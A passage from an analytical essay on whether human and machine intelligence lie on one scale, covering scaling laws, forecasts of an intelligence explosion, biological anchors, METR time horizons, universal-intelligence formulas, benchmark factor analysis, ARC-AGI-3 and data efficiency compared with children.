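*N* is the number of adjustable weights in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. *L* is the prediction error, calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token and averaging over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have an error of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

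*E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training. Both shrink as *N* and *D* grow, but each further increase reduces them by less.

The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and found that the formula as printed did not fit them. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded one exponent too far, and their fitting program had averaged errors where it should have added them, which made it stop too soon. With those problems fixed, the formula becomes

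*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

The table applies this to two real models, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and to two hypothetical larger versions of Chinchilla. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOPs, so making both the model and the data ten times as large takes 100 times as much computing.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Error from model size | Error from limited training | Total error |
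|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's computing | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 10,000 times Chinchilla's computing | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that Gopher was four times too large for its computing budget and should have been trained on four times as much text. They tested this by building Chinchilla, which used about the same amount of computing as Gopher and was larger than any model they had used to fit their prediction. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, as predicted.

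The weak form of the substrate objection does not apply to this kind of evidence. Both the data and the test came from machines, so nobody had to assume that weights resemble synapses or that training resembles evolution. A version of the objection does apply within computing, since a law fitted to one design of network, trained on one kind of text, may not hold for another.

The formula also counts against a simple reading of premise 4, that capacity does for machines what brain size did for animals. If Chinchilla were infinitely large but trained on no more text, the second term would vanish and the error would be 1.8172 + 0.0752, or about 1.892. That is slightly worse than the 1.886 of the model that is only ten times as large and has ten times as much text. Greater capacity can therefore help a great deal, but it soon stops helping unless experience grows with it.

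Later work has changed some details. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that choices about training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit information needed to reproduce their work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) nevertheless confirms the practical advice to increase model size and data together. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. In one set of experiments, its errors in predicting the results of larger models were about a third of the older formula's (0.47 against 1.48), but the two formulas' errors were almost the same for the most distant predictions (2.32 against 2.46).

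A bigger change is that the formula now covers less of what developers do. It describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put much more computing into later training with rewards and into letting a model work longer on each question, and the formula has no variables for either.

### Prediction error and ability

A lower error means better predictions, which is not yet the same as more intelligence. The error is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and that a better model gives the right step a probability of 90 per cent where the old one gave it 10 per cent. The average error falls by

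(ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) / 1,000 ≈ 0.002.

That reduction in error is about one-fortieth of the improvement from Chinchilla to a model with 100 times the compute, but it could be enough to give a system the ability to reason through a problem. A model could also get the same reduction by learning to predict commas slightly better.

Finding out how a model's error relates to its ability requires testing it on tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues did this, and Chinchilla, which had lower error than Gopher, also scored higher on a large set of exam questions. It averaged 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher. This is direct evidence that error and performance are linked for those questions, but it doesn't give a general rule for predicting one from the other. A model might gain a particular skill suddenly while its average error falls smoothly.

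### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve explosively. Chalmers had assumed that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design what he did.

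Thorstad's best evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced over 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry put vastly more people and money into them while the return on each unit of research fell eighteenfold.

The chip figure is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it first appears. There were about 21 doublings over those 43 years, so each one took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If AI systems did the research, and each doubling of chip capacity let twice as many of them run, the next doubling would need 1.14 times as much work but have twice as many workers. It would therefore take 1.14 ÷ 2, or 57 per cent, as long as the last one. Progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder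 to find. It would slow down only if each doubling took more than twice the work of the last.

That calculation assumes that progress requires only research. Thorstad has a stronger argument here, because some things are hard to speed up. New chip factories cost billions of dollars and take time to build, and the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. A single step that stays slow can hold back the whole process, as a fixed supply of text does in the scaling formula.

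He also claims that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear growth in performance. In chess and Go, for example, computing power grew exponentially while ratings rose in a straight line. But Elo ratings, which these games use, are logarithmic. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

so every extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points each decade improves linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad's observation is correct for ratings, but whether growth counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale someone picks.

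His warning about extending curves is hard to dispute. World population grew so fast in the mid-twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis makes a similar point about computing. He argues that growth follows S-shaped curves, and that small S-curves add up to a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil replied that calculations per second per dollar had grown for over a century without slowing, and that physics allows a further improvement of trillions of times. Both can be right, because growth may level off long after machines have surpassed people.

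### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt to connect the two trends. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A biological anchor is a biological quantity used to estimate how much computation training such a system would take.

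The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. Carlsmith's report had made 10¹⁵ FLOP/s a reasonable guess for the brain, and a person reaches the age of about 32 after 10⁹ seconds. That gives

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

If a brain needs that much computing to grow up and learn a profession, a machine trained with the methods of 2023 would have needed more to reach the same level. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, took about 20 times this amount to train, according to a June 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-4 could write fluently and do well in many exams, but it could not do the work of an adult professional.

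Cotra would not have been surprised, because she gave this anchor little weight. A baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. At the other extreme, she estimated the computing done by all nervous systems during evolution at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Between the two she placed several estimates that combine brain size with how artificial networks' need for data grows with their size. These depend heavily on how long a system has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well, which might be seconds or years. Her overall median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she changed it to about 2040.

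The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or about 56 doublings. At one doubling a year, choosing one over the other moves a forecast by more than half a century. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how the forecaster weights the anchors, and those weights don't come from biology.

Yudkowsky (2021) attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that the amount one uses is almost useless for estimating how much the other needs. Moravec had done the same kind of calculation decades earlier and reached a date that had since passed. Yudkowsky also repeated his point that better algorithms change what a given amount of computing can do. His argument is very close to the weak form of the substrate objection, though he expects machines to surpass people.

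Holden Karnofsky (2021), who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued Cotra's work for setting rough bounds on when such AI might arrive, not for pinpointing a date. This is a fair defence of the high anchors, because if evolution produced human intelligence with 10⁴¹ FLOP, that much is enough for at least one process, and people would probably need far less. But the bounds are so wide that they rule out very little.

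Yudkowsky's "almost nothing" may be slightly too strong. Before useful general-purpose language models existed, someone with no view about brains might have guessed that they would take 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, or 10³⁵. The first ones used within about a factor of 100 of the lifetime anchor. One rough match could easily be luck, and Cotra's range was wide enough that some anchor would have looked good whatever happened. This match is the only case so far in which a number from brains was close to a number that mattered for machines.

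### How the dates turned out

Moravec published his first forecast in *Mind Children* (1988), which put the human brain at about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected the best supercomputers to reach this by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. In his 1998 article, he raised the figure to 10¹⁴ but expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. His hardware forecasts were very good. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, and by 2025 a home graphics card costing around $2,000 could do about 10¹⁴. But he forecast intelligence badly, because no supercomputer of 2010 could do what a person does.

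Moravec also got the order wrong. He expected robots to progress through the abilities of lizards, mice and monkeys, one stage per decade from about 2010, and to reach the human level around 2040. Instead, language models were writing essays and computer programs in 2023, when no robot could do most household chores. Machines gained some human abilities without first matching a mouse at getting around a cluttered room. This should not have happened if a single scale of computing power determined what both animals and machines could do, and it is some of the best evidence for the weak form of the objection.

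In 2012 Proudfoot collected other predicted dates. Kurzweil had predicted hardware with the brain's capacity by 2010, software that matches human cognition by 2029, and the singularity in about 2045. The hardware prediction came true if one accepts estimates of the brain's capacity like Moravec's, and the other two are not yet due. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought in 2007 that a coordinated effort could reach the singularity by about 2016. Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 had already failed. Forecasters have predicted the growth of hardware far more accurately than what people would manage to do with it.

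Sceptics have a record too. Plebe and Perconti (2012), in *The Slowdown Hypothesis*, predicted that AI research would slow down as it succeeded, because studying one part of intelligence keeps revealing others that it depends on. Research on artificial vision, for example, split into separate work on motion, colour, shape, faces and attention. In their model, the distance from full intelligence is the sum of the shortfalls in all the known parts. Each shortfall shrinks exponentially, but every *T* years the number of parts grows by a factor of 2φ, where φ stands for how many parts lead to a new one. With φ = 0.6 and *T* = 5 years, the number of parts after a century is

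1.2²⁰ ≈ 38.

Every new part starts with the largest possible shortfall, so the total shortfall can rise even while each part improves. This result depends on researchers having to tackle each part separately. Plebe and Perconti mention that one discovery may help with many parts at once, citing early neural networks as an example, but they leave this possibility out of their equations. Large language models turned out to be such a discovery, since one training method improved translation, conversation, programming and much else together.

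They also made two checkable claims. The first was that IBM's Watson could barely hold an ordinary conversation, and they thought that such systems, which were not based on how brains work, were unlikely to be steps towards general intelligence. The second was that there was no example of an artificial system able to design new algorithms. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor did this in a narrow domain when it discovered new ways to multiply matrices, some of which take fewer multiplications than any method people had found.

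In a reply printed after their chapter, Yudkowsky argued that laws of diminishing returns are easy to invent but much harder to fit to history. He again used human ancestry as a counterexample, since evolution got from *Australopithecus* to humans in far less time than it had needed to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus*. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile in which each neutron releases 1.0006 new ones on average. After 10,000 rounds, there are about 400 times as many neutrons (1.0006^10,000). He argued that a model without that feedback cannot predict what happens when AI systems design AI systems.

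Human ancestry is a counterexample to a general law of slowdown, but we cannot use it to predict how fast machines will improve. The neutron example illustrates what happens if each round of improvement produces more than one round's worth of further improvement. He and Thorstad disagree about whether AI research is like that.

### The length of tasks that AI systems can do

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their 50 per cent time horizon, a much closer measure of useful ability than prediction error. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI systems on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a system's chance of success falls as the time a person needs goes up. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the system has a 50 per cent chance of success on this curve.

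*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and roughly 196 days for the whole series since 2019. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20 per cent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which systems succeed 80 per cent of the time.

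Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to produce a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and said that none had so far. This series is a good candidate. It does not show that a fixed amount of computing yields ever more ability, because developers also used far more computing each year. As with the chess ratings, the shape of the growth also depends on the scale, since going from one hour to two and then four is exponential in hours but linear in doublings. And a system that can do half of a particular set of software tasks may do much worse at work that has vaguer goals or requires persuading people.

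Like the scaling law, the series comes entirely from machines, so the weak form of the substrate objection does not affect it. Anyone who assumes the trend will continue could still be wrong.

By spring 2026, METR could no longer reliably measure the horizons of the strongest models. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's February model, Claude Opus 4.6. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) calls values above 16 hours unreliable because METR's set has too few tasks of that length to show where a strong system starts to fail. In June METR described its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust, and at the start of September its tracker had nothing later. Until METR has longer tasks, its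 measurements cannot show whether growth has slowed or continued.

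## Whether humans and machines can be measured on one scale

METR's time horizon measures machines by how long humans take to do the same tasks, but most of those tasks involve software. Anyone who claims that human and machine intelligence in general differ only in degree needs a broader measure that places every person and every machine on one scale.

### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They went through psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed what most of them share into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they describe an agent that acts and an environment that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In a game of guessing how coins will land, for example, the player is the agent and the winnings are the reward. The agent's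 intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

added up over every environment μ in a set E. The terms mean the following:

- π is the agent, described only by how likely it is to take each action after any given history.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
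- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

The weights keep an infinite sum finite. They also build in Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Because simple environments get more weight, an agent that expects simple patterns tends to score higher.

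Suppose only three environments existed, two simple ones that each take 5 bits to describe and chess, which takes 20. A chess machine that wins every game but earns nothing elsewhere scores 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000001. A basic learner that earns 0.1 in each simple environment and nothing at chess scores 2 × 0.1 × 2⁻⁵ = 0.00625, more than 6,000 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank IBM's Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

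No computer can calculate Υ, because none can calculate K. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell which of those will ever stop. A search can keep finding shorter descriptions without proving that it has found the shortest. Legg and Hutter accept this limit. They offer Υ as a definition rather than a test, and expect practical tests to approximate it with a finite sample of environments.

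A deeper problem is that K depends on the programming language. If the language in the example had a built-in command for chess, chess might take only 2 bits to describe. The chess machine would then score 0.25, 40 times the learner's score. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable languages changes K only by a small constant. But Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that any computer program can score close to the maximum if the language is chosen to suit it. The formula therefore gives a single scale only after someone has chosen a language, and it provides no basis for that choice.

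*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting environments this way. Legg and Hutter were unsure where a person would come on their scale, Υ. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, so they wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms. If so, Υ might measure something other than what people mean when they ask whether a machine is more intelligent than they are.

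### Kelly's many dimensions

The writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, that looking for a single scale is a mistake because intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He points out that nobody can rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses, cats and gorillas by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its other abilities are much weaker.

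Kelly is right that many comparisons have no single answer. The table gives a person and two machines made-up scores for three abilities.

| | Mathematics | Memory | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Machine A | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Machine B | 7 | 6 | 8 |

If all three abilities count equally, machine A beats the person by 20 to 18. If conversation counts double, the person wins by 25 to 23. But machine B beats the person with any positive weights. "Smarter than humans" has a clear meaning for a machine like B, even if intelligence has a thousand dimensions.

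Kelly doubts that anyone will build such a machine. He compares AI to industrial machines. As a group, they outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He argues that engineers have to make trade-offs, so a device that does everything will not excel at any one task.

This is a forecast, and it weakens his claim that the phrase has no meaning. The comparison with machinery is also doubtful, because a crane cannot turn into a pair of scissors, whereas one computer can run many programs and select the right one for each job. Trade-offs limit what engineers can build at a given time. A modern phone is a worse camera than the best dedicated camera, but it is a far better camera than the digital cameras of 1995, and a better calculator too.

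Kelly's forecast would be good if abilities were unrelated. Suppose a machine has a 90 per cent chance of beating people at each of 50 independent abilities. Its chance of beating them at all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. If the abilities rise and fall together, the chance is much higher. Good's intelligence explosion also needs only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, even if it is worse at other things.

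Kelly also argues that a very human-like mind would need human-like tissue. He grants that any computer could emulate human thinking with unlimited time and memory, but says that only equivalent substrates can think in equivalent ways in real time. Hardware does affect speed, as quantum computers show, but that doesn't mean only the same hardware is fast enough. Two computers with quite different chips, for example, can play the same film without a pause. Kelly's more modest prediction, that minds on silicon will have an unhuman mixture of strengths and weaknesses, can be checked.

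### A common factor among models

Psychologists asked whether intelligence is one ability or many long before computer scientists did. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this with a general factor, *g*, that contributes to performance on every test. In the simplest version of his model, each test has a loading, a number showing how strongly it reflects *g*. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.56.

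Researchers have applied factor analysis, which infers the loadings from the correlations, to language models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, covered 29 models and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac later found a general factor on which every benchmark loaded heavily, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), model size explained only 25 per cent of the variation in their general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to changes in the population of models.

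*Observational Scaling Laws*, as *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) is known for short, connected a small number of general capabilities to computing power. Its authors, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, assume that within a family of models, such as the Llama 2 models of different sizes, capability grows with the logarithm of the computing used in training:

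capability = θ × log₁₀(computing) + ν.

Each family has its own θ and ν. If one family gains two points for every tenfold increase in computing and another gains one, the second needs a hundredfold increase to gain what the first gains from a tenfold increase. So even among language models that run on the same sort of chip, we can't infer a model's capability from the amount of computing without knowing its family. Applying a trend from brains to machines raises the same problem on a larger scale.

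The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks, few of which everyone has run on every model. It works out their relative difficulty from the models that took more than one. The formula behind the index gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50 per cent. If *a* is 0.1, a model 20 points above that should get 88 per cent.

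Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and the index has no maximum. Epoch could as easily have chosen 0 and 1, so ratios between scores are meaningless, as they are for temperatures in Celsius. A score of 150 doesn't make GPT-5 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 23°C is not 15 per cent hotter than 20°C. Equal gaps in score represent equal gaps in capability only if the assumed curve is right. An index like this can rank systems, but Chalmers's definition of superintelligence compares the gap between machine and human with the gap between human and mouse. Using the index to apply that definition would require better reasons for its units.

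Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and the figure was nearly as high for benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as for those from the same field (0.79). In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for what a single number leaves out. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark contributed to it positively. Many scores were missing, and Burnham filled the gaps using scores from the most similar models, which may have strengthened patterns already present in the known scores.

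The second component had borderline statistical significance. Models with a high value on it did well at using computers and carrying out long tasks, and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's recognised this as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Claude models had the five highest values, and OpenAI models had the five lowest.

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that whatever improves it improves everything, or they may have many unrelated abilities that all rise because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. He takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a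 by-product. If that explanation is right, progress in machines depends on how much developers spend on each skill, and a better model doesn't simply have more of one underlying ability.

### People do not vary as models do

A factor describes how the members of a group differ from each other, and it can change when the group does. Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children aged 5 to 15, because both grow with age, but they are hardly correlated among 30-year-olds. The models in Epoch's data come from several years of rapid progress, so their scores may rise together with release date, as shoe size and vocabulary do with age. Newer models have more computing power, better data and better training methods, and they do better at nearly everything. These improvements don't explain why one adult does better than another on an intelligence test.

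Psychologists don't agree on what produces the human factor either. According to process overlap theory, it appears because different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, not because a single ability lies behind it. The human and machine factors could therefore both be statistically real even if the mechanisms that produce them have nothing in common.

People and models are also hard to place on one index because they can do well on different benchmarks. Suppose a person scores 95 per cent on a set of visual puzzles and 25 per cent on graduate-level science questions, while a model scores 20 per cent on the puzzles and 85 per cent on the science. On a single scale, a higher capability must mean a higher expected score on every benchmark, but here each scores higher on one benchmark. Changing the difficulty of either benchmark doesn't help, so no one-dimensional index can fit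 these four scores well.

One way around this is to rate the tasks rather than the test-takers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduces 18 scales for what a question demands, such as how much reasoning or specialised knowledge it needs. Written instructions, rather than comparisons between systems, define the levels on each scale, so the levels stay the same when better models appear. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In principle, one could rate a person the same way. The result would be a profile of 18 numbers rather than a single score, so Kelly could accept it.

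Another way is to keep the statistical approach but allow several abilities. When researchers did this in the summer of 2026 with four abilities, the best models ranked above every group of people in scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they ranked above average people but below experts in most of the 10 fits. Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. To get stable results, the researchers had to assume that an expert is at least as good as an average person at everything, which builds part of the human ranking into the results. Even so, 4 of the 10 fits disagreed with the rest about where people rank on long practical tasks. These measurements show that the profiles of people and models differ, but they are too sparse to determine exactly by how much.

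### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, focuses on something people find easy. Players are given simple two-dimensional games without instructions and have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach that goal. People without preparation solved all 135 original games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the best model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 per cent.

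The scoring is strict. For each level that a model completes, it gets

(human actions ÷ model's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the model 100, the model gets 1 per cent for the level, not 10. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. Most people would therefore score well below 100 per cent themselves. A player who finished every level but used 44 per cent more actions than the reference player would get (1 ÷ 1.44)², or 48 per cent. That happens to be what OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored on the public games, although some of them may have lost points by leaving levels unfinished.

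Models improved quickly. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, nearly four times the previous record. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and the game, and these two differ in what they let the model remember.

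With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, reports that the official setup discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra are consistent with it.

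The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark. This distinction seems reasonable. Human testers didn't lose their train of thought after each move, so the second harness is arguably fairer for comparing models with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other because it treats them all alike.

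With the second harness and its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten, but the result was still a large change from March. Astra wrote itself short notes in a kind of algebra, recording where objects were, how they interacted, and which moves to make in which order.

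The substrate cannot explain the gap, because the gap closed between March and September with models that ran on the same general kind of chip. It is less clear what closed it. Once the benchmark was public, developers could study its format and train on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's leap with its result on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this fits training on particular types of puzzle. No comparable private test settles whether such training explains Astra's result.

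ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. The result is strong evidence against the specific claim that machines cannot learn the rules of a new situation from as little experience as people need.

People were still much cheaper. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost ARC Prize about $19,000. ARC Prize paid human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, and estimates that the energy a brain uses in that time would cost 0.6 cents as electricity. The price of running a model covers chips, buildings and profit as well as power, so these figures don't give a ratio of energy use. Energy use depends directly on the hardware, so it is where the substrate is most likely to matter, but the gap in cost has no bearing on whether a machine can do the task.

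### The words a child hears

A child hears somewhat less than 100 million words by the age of 13, or about 20,000 a day. The language model Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is roughly a trillion words, or 10,000 times as many. Later models used even more. This looks like a difference in how children and models learn, and the objectors could reasonably ask whether living tissue is responsible for it.

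The BabyLM Challenge, started by Alex Warstadt and colleagues in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from about as much language as a child hears. Competitors train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, much of it children's books and transcribed speech. The organisers test its grammar and its understanding of short texts. In the first year, the winning entry did better on these tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried giving the model easy sentences first, as parents often do, but this mostly failed to help. Improving the network design and training procedure worked better.

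The winners went over the same text many times, while a child hears most sentences once. In 2025 the organisers limited competitors to ten passes. In the second round, in 2024, entries that used more computation tended to do better, so the models needed less data partly because they used more computation. The tests are also narrow. A BabyLM model can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one, but a 12-year-old can also explain a joke, plan a birthday party and argue a point.

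The scaling law for language models gives a rough idea of whether size alone would close the gap. By the corrected formula, a model of unlimited size would match Chinchilla's total error of 1.974 if

2085.43 / *D*^0.3658 = 1.974 − 1.8172,

which gives *D* ≈ 190 billion tokens. That is about one-seventh of what Chinchilla used, but still more than 1,000 times what a child hears. If the formula holds so far beyond the models behind it, larger models learn more from each word, but the gain levels off long before they reach a child's efficiency.

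BabyLM competitors used ordinary chips and got much more from each word by changing the training method, so the method explains at least part of the gap. The rest could have several causes besides the substrate. A child sees, touches and acts on the things that people talk about, although sight cannot be essential, because blind children learn to talk. A child also gets answers to questions. And evolution shaped the brain before the child heard a word, whereas a network starts from random weights.

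The comparison is also uneven because a large model learns things from its trillion words that no child does, such as how to write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, chemistry and medieval history. Nobody knows how many words a child's brain would need to learn all this, because no one lives long enough to hear a trillion words, which would take about 137,000 years at 20,000 words a day.

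### Learning after deployment

Bray thought that a brain's wiring depends on continuous development through use. A person who plays a new game for an hour has a slightly different brain afterwards and usually plays better the next day. Most language models' weights stop changing when training ends, however much the models are used afterwards. A model can still learn within a session, because everything in its context (the text it can take into account at one time) affects what it does next, but it loses what it learned when that text is removed.

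Written notes make up for some of this. In *Continual Harness*, Karten describes an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and keeps revising its own stored notes. Each note has a confidence level from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for something the agent has confirmed repeatedly. The agent reviews its notes at regular intervals and whenever it loses a game or completes a level. The confidence levels keep the agent from treating an early wrong guess as a rule. The model's weights stay the same, and only the text it works from improves.

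The usefulness of notes depends on the model that writes and reads them, and newer models are much better at this. On the standard harness, which keeps little besides notes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent. But notes can hold only what can be put into words. A person cannot learn to ride a bicycle just by reading instructions, and a model that needed thousands of examples to learn a skill in training may not be able to learn it from a summary of those examples.

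Changing a network's weights after deployment is technically easy because it takes the same arithmetic as training, but the network tends to lose old knowledge as it gains new knowledge. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network one set of addition facts and then another, and learning the second set wiped out most of the first. This happens because the same weights store many different things. Engineers can reduce the loss by mixing old examples in with the new ones. Some neuroscientists think the brain does something similar when the hippocampus replays recent experiences to the cortex, often during sleep.

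Storage and testing are also practical obstacles. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per weight. Giving each of a million users a separate copy would require 2 million terabytes, although engineers can store small sets of changes instead of whole copies. The company would also have to test a system whose behaviour kept changing afterwards. For these reasons, developers mostly collect new data and release a new version some months later.

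None of these obstacles comes from silicon itself. A computer can alter any stored number billions of times, and it can restore the old values if a change turns out badly, which a brain cannot do. The separation of memory from processing may still contribute, because a conventional computer has to move each weight between the two to change it, which makes constant learning slower and uses more energy. But forgetting would remain a problem even if computing took no time or energy, and no one has shown that making models larger is enough to solve it.
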